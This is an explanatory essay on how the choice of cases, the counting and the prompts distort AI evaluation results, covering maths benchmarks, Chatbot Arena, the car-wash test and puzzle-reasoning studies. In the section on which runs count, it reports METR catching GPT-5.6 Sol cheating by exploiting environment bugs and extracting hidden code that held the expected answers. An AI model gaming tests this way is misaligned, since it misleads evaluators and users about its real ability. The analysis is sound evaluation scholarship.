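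According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, these successes "function as an existence proof" that AI can contribute to research mathematics. Judging how often it succeeds also requires the number of problems tried. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia, for example, solved four open Erdős problems in a study of 700. Reporting only the four would be accurate, but it would make the result sound more impressive.

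In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that, it said, had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls them "a selection". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without solving. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, agreed that the results were a big deal but wanted the price to include the cost of failed attempts. Neither complaint casts doubt on the proofs, although some researchers suspected that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work.

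Companies can choose to report their failures. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), for example, shares its model's attempts at all ten problems in a set that outside mathematicians chose. In October 2026 the company released 722 manuscripts, which Liu says came from about 4,000 attempted problems. If each manuscript settled one problem correctly, the success rate would be about 18%. However, OpenAI had not verified about half of the manuscripts, and it sorted the 722 into only 372 families of results. Within days it had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised 14 more. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but readers at least have an approximate number of attempts to use as the denominator.

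Some of the latest claims are too new to count either way. A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, posted on 20 November 2026, had not been independently checked when Liu wrote.

### Two, five or seventeen out of 68

The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that in this field "successes are announced and failures are not". *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, quotes him and adds that announced solutions are "a numerator without a denominator". Tao also complains that companies often don't disclose costs, that nobody knows how much human experts helped, and that parts of a solution may already have been in the literature. Adamczewski, who works at Epoch AI, and Bloom built a benchmark to address these problems and let people compare models on the same tasks.

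Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his site, picking the most interesting and difficult he could find. He required that a human who settled any of them could publish the solution in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs, so that software can check every step. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300, a limit of 72 hours and no internet access.

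Five models took the test around the end of August 2026. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Astra also settled a third conjecture during that run, the one with the most history. Erdős wanted to know how small N can be if you pick n whole numbers between 1 and N so that no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two satisfy this condition with N = 2ⁿ⁻¹, and he conjectured that no other choice could improve on this by more than a constant factor. Astra disproved the conjecture. But Epoch AI hadn't known Astra's prices when it ran the test and had calculated its costs at the rates of a cheaper model. At the real prices the solution cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score. A company announcing its own result would have been under some pressure to count it.

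Epoch AI then made further, less systematic attempts with bigger budgets and different settings. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Another 172 attempts, on 56 other conjectures, produced nothing. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had been solved by any method, according to the running count on Epoch AI's web page *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's October release.

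| Solved | Who tried, and how | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 68 | Astra, one attempt each, at most $300 per attempt | How often does this model solve such a problem on one affordable try? |
| 5 of 68 | Astra, any of Epoch AI's attempts, over $220,000 in all | How many can it solve at least once if somebody keeps trying? |
| 17 of 68 | Anybody, with any method and budget | How many are no longer open? |

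The figure of two is more useful to somebody deciding whether to spend $300 on a similar problem. The figure of five is a better guide to what the model can solve, and it is a minimum, since more attempts might have solved more problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that the five is not a benchmark score, because budgets varied and some problems got more attempts than others.

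The repeated attempts also show which successes Astra could reproduce. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, so its score of two wasn't a fluke. It proved problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture about trees inside graphs, in one of three attempts, for $363. A headline saying that AI proved a famous conjecture for $363 would be true but would leave out nearly all of the $220,000.

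Pooling even two runs can raise a score. On an earlier Epoch AI benchmark with 48 problems, GPT-5 Pro solved six (13%) in each of two runs. They were not the same six, so Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives its combined score as eight (17%).

The 3% score may understate mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take much more work than finding it. The original disproof of the unit-distance conjecture was 18 pages long, and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines. The choice of problems also lowered the scores. Unlike SaliTrap's problems, the 68 weren't filtered against a particular model. But people had been trying AI systems on Bloom's whole list for months, and any problem a system had solved was no longer open and couldn't be chosen. That makes the zeros of the models already in use somewhat less surprising.

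### Two hundred conjectures at random

Bloom picked problems that mattered to mathematicians, whereas *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary ones. Its dataset, OpenConjecture, collects conjectures from mathematics papers posted online since February 2026. Two rounds of screening by language models removed conjectures that seemed already settled, leaving 1,924. Jenne and colleagues then drew 200 papers at random and one conjecture at random from each, so that a few papers with many conjectures couldn't dominate the sample.

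They gave the models up to three passes:

1. GPT-5.6 Sol received the conjecture and the whole paper, could search the web, and had to return a proof, a counterexample or a verdict of "unresolved".
2. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro took the unresolved conjectures. It saw the first attempt and the relevant definitions but could not search the web.
3. GPT-6 Astra Pro took whatever was left, with both earlier attempts to build on.

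| | Counterexamples | Proofs | Still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 49 | 33 | 118 |
| Second pass | 15 | 11 | 92 |
| Third pass | 6 | 11 | 75 |
| Total | 70 | 55 | 75 |

The models proposed answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures. Based on median costs, the three passes together cost about $3 per conjecture.

Each answer then went to a fresh copy of the model that wrote it for review, and 84% passed. That is about 105 answers, or just over half the sample. No expert checked any of them. A model may repeat its mistakes when it reviews its own work, so it is only mildly encouraging that all 17 answers from the third pass survived the review. Jenne and colleagues warn in bold type against treating these numbers as rates of newly solved problems.

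Some counterexamples were correct but not very useful, because they took advantage of loose wording. One model refuted a conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has a single element, and another offered a graph with one vertex and labelled it a "literal counterexample". Pointing out a small slip, such as a missing "nontrivial", doesn't settle what the mathematician wanted to know. The instructions had asked the models to read each conjecture in the spirit its authors intended. In the later passes, though, the study may sometimes be at fault, because the extracts the models received often left out assumptions stated elsewhere in the paper.

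A model classified the counterexamples that had passed review. It labelled about 60% of those from the first two passes "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would routinely try them, and put five of the six from the third pass in a more demanding category. Nine proofs concerned conjectures that a later paper had already settled, although three of the nine included an independent argument. Other proofs followed almost immediately from known results, and some looked original to reviewers who were not specialists.

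The unresolved answers could also mislead people. Jenne and colleagues write that these answers give the impression that the model has nearly finished. In one case, the central inequality in the previous attempt was false, according to the next model.

A list of breakthroughs contains only the problems that somebody solved and thought worth announcing. The random sample also includes 75 conjectures on which three models made no progress and dozens of answers too minor to announce. Because the 200 conjectures were chosen at random, the share that received a proposed answer should be within about seven percentage points of the share for all such papers. But sampling can't establish whether the answers are right. Experts still have to read the 105 proposed answers, and they might accept nearly all of them or fewer than half. The study also tested models from only one company and did not measure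 how much its results would vary if repeated.

Someone could now quote 63% to praise these systems or 3% to belittle them. The figures differ mainly because Jenne and colleagues counted any proposed answer to ordinary conjectures, some of which nobody may ever have tried to prove, while Adamczewski and Bloom counted only machine-checked answers to questions, most of which experts had failed to answer for decades.

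### Testing 27 models and publishing one

A company can also select among models. On Chatbot Arena, a popular website for comparing chatbots, users type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model using the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom, much as chess ratings do.

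Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena before choosing one to release. They counted 27 from Meta before the release of Llama 4. A score based on a limited number of votes is partly luck, so the highest of many scores will tend to overstate that version's quality, even if all the versions are equally good.

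To test this, they entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. They also simulated the effect of testing more versions, but the paper reports the result inconsistently. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 from 20.

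Arena, as the site is now called, disputed much of this. Its operators replied that they had published their testing policy in March 2024, that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that they listed scores only for models the public could use. They also objected that the simulation relied on an arbitrary spread of scores. They calculated that a company testing 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would shrink to nothing as new votes came in. On the usual rating scale, a model with an 11-point lead is expected to win about 51.6% of the time, and one with a 50-point lead about 57%.

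The operators are right about the simulation, and their point about new votes is a good one as far as luck is concerned. They are less convincing when they say that the difference between the identical copies is only noise because the margins of error overlap. Singh and colleagues agree that the copies were equally good, but object that a company may choose which noisy score to keep. Willison had similarly criticized the site's first response, which he thought skipped over the cherry-picking.

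New votes also can't remove the advantage of choosing the version whose style Arena voters like best. Arena's operators consider this a service because it helps companies find their best models. That is reasonable if the public then gets the same model. When Meta's Maverick rose to second place in April 2025, users were puzzled because the version they could use didn't seem that good. The version on the leaderboard may have been a slightly different one, "optimized for conversationality", according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

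Singh and colleagues also have a stake, which they disclose. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began investigating after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few comparisons. The operators promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, they would mark its score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

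### Choosing the benchmark

Companies also decide which tests to prepare for and which scores to advertise. Singh and colleagues trained one model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test with questions in the same style, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved very little on other tasks. The result shows that a company could double one score without making its model much better at anything else, and then advertise that score. It doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the live site, because, as Arena's operators pointed out, ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge.

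AI companies sometimes fund the benchmarks used to test their models. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems on which GPT-5 Pro twice scored 13%, along with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20, which lets it check whether OpenAI's models do suspiciously well on the problems the company has seen.

Academic developers choose their examples too. Liu helped to build several harnesses for mathematical research, and he prints a table comparing them with ordinary models on six tasks. In every row, the model alone fails or misses something and the harness succeeds. He labels the table "selected results" and warns that his notes are biased towards his own work. The table is decent evidence that a good harness can succeed where a model alone would fail, but a mathematician can't use it to estimate how often that will happen with her own problems.

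## How far can the choice of cases move the result?

Anyone who tries a system enough times can get an embarrassing failure or an impressive success from it. A short calculation gives the number of tries needed.

### How many tries it takes

Suppose a system fails a certain kind of question with probability p, and each try is independent of the others. The chance that it gets all of n tries right is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is

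1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a system fails 1% of the time, a critic who tries 300 questions has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure to publish. Likewise, if a system solves a certain kind of problem 5% of the time, a developer who runs it 50 times on such problems has a 92% chance of getting at least one solution to announce.

| How often the event happens | Tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once |
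|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

These numbers are small for a company and even smaller for the public. If 3,000 people try the same chatbot in one evening, somebody will probably see a one-in-a-thousand mistake and post it, even if nobody is cherry-picking.

A single published failure is weak evidence about how often a system fails. In 300 tries, a system that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 30% of the time will both nearly always produce at least one failure. You could distinguish them by the full count, which would be about three failures for the first and about 90 for the second.

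Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to safety in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model that gives only safe answers in a small trial may still reveal dangerous information when it handles billions of requests. They estimate how likely each query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then use how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases to forecast what will happen with up to a thousand times as many.

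Even a tester who reports every run has to choose how to summarize the results. In an example from *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a model writes a working program in three of five trials. Of the ten possible groups of three trials, all include at least one success, because only two trials failed, so the estimated chance of at least one success in three tries is 100%. Only one group consists entirely of successes, so the estimated chance of three successes in a row is 10%. Five trials are too few for either estimate to be precise. If the true success rate were exactly 60%, the two figures would be 94% and 22%. The higher figure matters to a programmer who can check each program and discard the bad ones, and the lower one to someone who has to use whatever the model writes.

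### What a clean record can show

By the *rule of three*, a tester who finds no failures in n independent tries can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

The rule comes from finding the failure rate p at which n tries would have a 5% chance of producing no failures, which means solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 26% for ten tries and just under 3% for 100. Writing about drug trials, they warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because none of a handful of patients had a side effect.

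The same warning applies to tests of AI systems. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, given a particular set of instructions, answered a question correctly in 100 out of 100 trials, and calls this "perfect accuracy". The model could still fail that question up to 3% of the time. Because all 100 trials used the same question, they set no upper limit on how often it fails other questions.

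The rule also applies to critics who claim that AI cannot do a task. If they have watched a system fail 20 times in a row, they can be confident only that it succeeds less than about 14% of the time.

All of this assumes that the tries are independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes this assumption explicitly when it projects how many failures a model will produce in sustained use. The assumption is reasonable for repeated runs of one prompt in fresh conversations, but much less so for ten rewordings of one question, because a model that fails on the first may well fail on the other nine for the same reason.

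### Turning failures into a test

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and somebody makes the 100 failures into a new test. The model's existing answers necessarily score 0 out of 100 on that test. The reasons for the failures affect both the model's score on a second run and the score of another model that also gets 90% of the original questions right.

| Why the first model failed | First model, second run | Equally able second model |
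|---|---|---|
| Chance: every question carries the same 10% risk, and the models' errors are unrelated | about 90 | about 90 |
| Its own blind spots: it always fails these 100 questions | 0 | about 90 |
| Blind spots that both models share | 0 | 0 |
| A mixture: both models always fail the same 50 questions and have about a 5% chance of failing each of the other 950 | about 47 | about 47 |

If the first model's errors are due to chance, the new test is no harder than the original questions, and the model scored zero only because the test kept the questions from its unlucky runs. If the first model has blind spots that other models don't share, the test can rank a weaker model far above it. For example, a model that gets 80% of the original questions right, and whose errors are unrelated to the first model's, would score about 80% on the new test. If two models share the same blind spots,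 both can get 90% of the original questions right and still look useless on the new test.

Real errors seem to be a mixture of chance and systematic errors, with a large systematic part. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on several school mathematics problems, changing the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each problem. In one problem about juggling, the fraction 2/7 appeared in about 82% of one model's failures, so a tester who happened to leave out that fraction would have missed about four-fifths of them. The concentrations were similar for the other two models on other problems, at 86% and 81%. However, the researchers took a majority vote over repeated runs before counting a failure, which removes most chance errors. A tester who counted single runs would probably find the failures more spread out.

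Different models also share many of their errors. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used one of 18 language models of the time to remove the easy questions from an existing test, then gave the rest to all 18. Most models had scored between 80% and 90% on a test about whether one sentence follows from another. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%, which was only slightly better than guessing. If the models' errors had been unrelated, most of these scores would barely have moved.

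Phang and colleagues also found that the filter kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed. Some of the weaknesses that models appear to share may therefore be cases where they disagree with the answer key.

More recent models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one-third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers even more often. These figures measure how often two models make the same mistake when both fail a question, not how often both fail the same question, so they don't directly show how a second model would do on a filtered test.

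*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 failed on the other 1.6%. That is far more than chance would produce. If the models' errors were unrelated, all 15 would miss only about one question in a million, even if each model missed 40% of the questions. Still, when one model failed a question, some other model nearly always answered it correctly.

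In the same data, the best single model scored 90.5% and a majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%. Someone who used the answer key to pick the best of the 15 answers each time could report 98.4%.

### Fifty-three models and a car wash

A real test in February 2026 allowed a comparison of several ways of counting. It started with a social media post about four chatbots, according to *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, all four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

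Four days later the company Opper published a larger test, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model got the question once and then ten more times. On the first run, 11 of the 53 models correctly answered "drive", but only five gave that answer on all ten repeats. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% said "drive".

| Way of counting | Result |
|---|---|
| Models right on all ten repeats | 5 of 53 (9%) |
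| Repeats right, over all models | 106 of 530 (20%) |
| Models right on the first run | 11 of 53 (21%) |
| Models right at least once in ten repeats | 20 of 53 (38%) |

The choice of models can move the result much further. Repeating the test only on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 would have given 30 correct answers out of 30, while repeating it only on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o would have given 0 out of 30. Wunderlich's remark that 90% of models can't reliably handle the question counts every model on the list equally, although some were old or small and Gemini 2.5 Pro appears twice, once as an "EU" version.

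Ten repeats are also too few to show that a model never answers correctly. Wunderlich writes that the 33 models with no correct answers in ten "never get it right", but by Carter and Woolson's formula, a model with that record could still be right up to 26% of the time. One of the 33, Perplexity's Sonar, had answered correctly in the first run, before the ten repeats, with the argument that walking burns calories and that producing food causes pollution.

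But the first run supports Wunderlich about most of the others. He made it before anyone knew which models would later score zero, so it is a fair check on them, and 32 of the 33 were wrong that time too. It also supports him about the five models with perfect scores, which were all right on the first run. Wunderlich says that GPT-5, with seven correct answers in ten, is about as reliable as the average person, but that score is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

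Opper sells access to AI models, and the post recommends the company's own features for giving models more context. That is a reason to want other people to repeat the test, though Wunderlich did offer the data from every run for download. His setup could also affect the answers. He made the models choose between "walk" and "drive" and give their reasoning, with no other instructions and with each provider's default settings.

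Default settings may have lowered some models' scores. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the IBM scientist Chris Hay says that the models that fail are typically small or have "thinking" switched off. Wunderlich's results only partly support this. Grok-4.1 was right eight times in ten with reasoning and never without it, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was right every time.

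Two independent repeats also found the failure, but at different rates. Li and colleagues tested seven models that anyone can download, using six wordings of the question, and compared the probabilities the models gave to "walk" and "drive". Six of the seven preferred walking in all six wordings. The other, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all six, although it had been right only one time in ten in Wunderlich's test. The tests used different distances, wordings and ways of answering, so it is hard to tell which of these explains the different results.

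In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Christopher Horrocks used ordinary chat apps between March and May 2026 and got the wrong answer in 34 of 89 runs, or 38%, compared with 80% of Wunderlich's repeats. Horrocks tested a different mix of systems, some of them newer, and often tried the same system with thinking on and off. With thinking off, four GPT models gave the same wrong answer, word for word. These count as four failures in his total, though they look much more like a single repeated failure.

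Wunderlich chose the question because people were already sharing models' mistakes on it, so his 20% success rate applies only to that question and not to common sense in general.

Questions of this type can also make a model look better than it is. A model that always recommends driving would pass the car-wash test without recognising that the car has to be there. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small change removes the catch, such as going to the car wash only to buy a gift card. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly every time the catch was there, but wrongly made the same choice 18% of the time when it was gone. Its average over both kinds was 91%, which moved it from first place to fourth. GPT-5.4 fell from 92% to about 80%. All ten models scored higher when only the questions with a catch were counted, so a test made up only of trick questions may overstate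 what models can do.

### Which runs count?

A tester can also select cases after the runs, by deciding which ones count. In June 2026 the nonprofit research group METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR's main measure is the *50% time horizon*, the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating runs.

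| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | METR gives none |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behavior was the same for both. The model's ranking also changes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the 11.3-hour estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

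Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on the runs METR kept. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding those runs removes likely failures and makes it look more capable. Discarding also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which helps explain why the interval runs from 13 hours to more than a year.

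METR's usual rule is the easiest to defend, since a user who forbids a shortcut doesn't get what she asked for if the model takes it. But the rule could understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. METR suspects that its own prompts and task wording also affect how often models cheat.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of the best existing systems based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change any of its conclusions.

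### Working back to the whole

To correct for how the cases were chosen, a reader needs to know how many the tester tried, what rule the tester used to decide which to keep, and what happened on repeated runs.

The number of cases tried often makes the biggest difference, whether the examples shown are failures or successes. A critic who shows 12 failures may have found them in 40 tries, a failure rate of 30%, or in 1,200 tries, a rate of 1%.

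The rule for dropping cases matters because it determines what the missing cases were like. If the tester dropped cases at random, the remaining ones still give a fair estimate. If the tester dropped every case that an earlier model got right, the reader needs to know how many were dropped. Marcus and Davis did not record that number in 2020.

Repeated runs separate bad luck from blind spots, but only if the tester repeats the successes as well as the failures. Take the mixed case from the filtering example, in which a model failed 100 of 1,000 questions. The tester re-runs the 100 failures, and the model fails 53 of them again. The tester then re-runs 200 of the 900 successes, chosen at random, and the model fails ten, or 5%. Weighting each group by its share of the original questions gives

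0.1 × 53% + 0.9 × 5% = 9.8%,

which is very close to the 10% failure rate the model started with. A tester who re-ran only the failures would have seen its score rise from 0 to 47 out of 100, and might have reported an improvement in a model that hadn't changed.

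## When does a failure show that an ability is missing?

A model can fail a task it is able to do, for example because it runs out of room to write the answer. A failure is therefore stronger evidence that an ability is missing when a model with the ability would rarely fail under the same conditions. Suppose a poorly written prompt makes a model with the ability fail 30% of the time, while a model without it fails 95% of the time. A reader who considered the two equally likely beforehand should be about 76% confident after one failure that the ability is missing. If a better prompt cut the first rate to 5% and left the second unchanged, one failure would justify 95% confidence.

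To show that an ability is missing, a critic has to rule out other explanations for the failure. Repeated runs deal with bad luck, and the rest need separate checks.

| Other explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The prompt misled the model | Reword the question, or add general advice that gives away nothing about the answer |
| The model had too little time to reason | Raise the limit, and find out whether the model had used up the old one |
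| It lacked a tool or a memory | Supply one, and test the model on tasks that the tool's designers never saw |
| The answer was too long to write out | Work out the length of a full answer, and find where the first mistake occurs |
| The question is ambiguous or impossible, or the grading is wrong | Have experts solve it, and read the replies that the grader rejected |

Scores often don't show these differences. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, states in the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that if a model can't produce a full set of answers, the remaining tasks count as incorrect. Readers therefore can't tell from the score whether the model answered a task wrongly or didn't finish it.

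### Changing the prompt on the car-wash question

The car-wash question from the previous section is a convenient test of the first explanation. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, repeating the question 20 times with each of six sets of instructions.

| Instructions | Answered "drive" |
|---|---|
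| None | 0 of 20 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Adviser, plus facts about the user and her car | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Adviser, plus structured reasoning | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Adviser, structured reasoning and facts | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| All of these, plus further background on the situation | 20 of 20 (100%) |

The structured reasoning was a formula people use to prepare for job interviews. The model had to set out the situation, task, action and result, in that order. In all 17 successes with this formula alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it described the task as getting the person there.

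The facts about the user, including that her Honda Civic was parked in the driveway, helped much less than the formula, so the model's main problem probably wasn't a lack of information. SaliTrap similarly found that models often had knowledge they failed to use. In Jo's tests, about a tenth of the failed replies even mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. One of them recommended walking and added, "You can drive your car through the wash bay when you arrive".

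With 20 trials, a score of 85% is compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 97%. The evidence that the formula helped is still strong, because the score without it was zero. The evidence about the last two rows is weak. Jo writes that the facts and the background were both necessary for perfect reliability, but if the true success rates were equal, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as 17 versus 20 successes out of 20 about 23% of the time.

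Jo's experiment nearly failed because of its grading. The first scoring program looked for the words "walk" and "drive" and classed any reply that discussed both as ambiguous, so every set of instructions in the first run scored 0%. Anyone who saw only those scores would have concluded that none of the instructions made any difference.

Jo then tried the formula on the next model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the formula in a ten-line prompt, the model answered correctly every time. Jo also develops an interview-coaching app whose instructions to the model run to more than 60 lines. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* reports that when those instructions included the same formula, the model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in six of 20 with another.

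Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to give its conclusion before it has reasoned. In one informal trial, the reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, and ended with advice to drive. The explanation is plausible, but Jo didn't test it by removing those instructions, and the long and short prompts differed in many other ways. Jo also didn't ask Sonnet 4.6 the question without any instructions, so the formula might have contributed little to the perfect score.

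With the second profile, Jo's software found seven replies stating that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of them passed. Four of the six passing replies didn't state it. Software that matches phrases will miss some statements, but these results suggest that the final answer alone isn't a reliable sign of what a model knows.

### Does a helpful prompt give the answer away?

A critic could say that the formula supplied part of the reasoning. How fair this is depends on what the prompt contains. The question "What needs to be accomplished?" fits almost any practical problem and gives no information about cars.

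Whenever a model recommended walking, Jo followed up by asking, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" Without the formula, the model then corrected itself at least 95% of the time. The question practically contains the answer, as Jo admits, so these corrections show little more than that the model can answer correctly when given a hint.

A prompt could also help merely by pushing the model towards "drive". Paired questions like those Li and colleagues wrote would show whether this happened, but Jo used only one question.

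Even a completely general prompt supplies the decision to stop and state the goal. Whether that matters depends on the claim. The 17 successes count against the claim that Sonnet 4.5 *can't* work out that the car has to be there. But if the claim is that Sonnet 4.5 gives sensible everyday advice, the 20 failures count against it, because ordinary users don't begin their questions with a reasoning formula. Calling the failure "just a prompting problem" rebuts the first claim but doesn't defend the second, especially when a working product's own prompt brought the failure back.

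### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 researchers at Apple made a much more ambitious attempt to find a missing ability. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They worried that familiar mathematics exams were contaminated, so they used four puzzles that they could make larger step by step:

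- In the *Tower of Hanoi*, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. There are three pegs, and the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In *Checker Jumping*, the player swaps n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In *River Crossing*, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
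- In *Blocks World*, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each size and used software to check every move. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

Shojaee and colleagues found that ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. The reasoning models were ahead on medium puzzles, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones. Near that point, the reasoning models began writing shorter chains of thought, although they were mostly well below their length limit. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt for two of the puzzles, the models still failed at about the same size. The researchers concluded that reasoning models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities.

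Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that most of this came from the design of the test. Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

Lawsen objected, among other things, that some Tower of Hanoi solutions were too long for the models' output limit. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits, but a 13-disk solution takes about 82,000, which doesn't. Failures above 12 disks were therefore not evidence about reasoning, and Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped them.

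But the models' accuracy had begun to collapse at seven or eight disks. An eight-disk solution has 255 moves and needs only about 2,550 tokens, and the first illegal move typically came around move 40. Lawsen at first put the limit much lower by assuming that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step, but later corrected that assumption. Lawsen now argues that models often choose to stop early, and cites one that wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

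That explains why a list stops halfway, but not why it has an illegal move near the beginning. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from a small model, Qwen3-4B, on seven disks. The first 22 moves were legal, but move 23 was not, and more illegal moves followed. At move 63 the model wrote that all the disks had arrived, though the shortest solution takes 127 moves.

Small slips that add up seem a better explanation. If a model gets each move right with probability q, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole n-disk solution right with probability

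q^(2ⁿ − 1).

If a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99% of the time, its chance of solving the puzzle without an error is 73% with five disks, 8% with eight and about 0.003% with ten. A graph would show its success rate falling sharply, even though its accuracy on each move stayed the same.

Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random word choice caused the failures by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable next token. It still collapsed at eight disks, though with the usual randomness it had solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. This rules out random word choice as the main cause, but a model with no randomness can still lose track of a disk. They have better evidence that slips don't happen at a constant rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. If the rate were constant, the first slip should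 come equally early in both.

Lawsen also found that some of the puzzles were impossible. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which re-examined the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing the following month, gives the exact condition. If the boat holds k people, n pairs can cross only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1. Shojaee and colleagues had used a boat for three with six or more pairs, so no solution existed and every model scored zero. They have since removed these puzzles as well. Their appendix says the puzzle's dynamics "shift considerably" at that size, which understates the problem.

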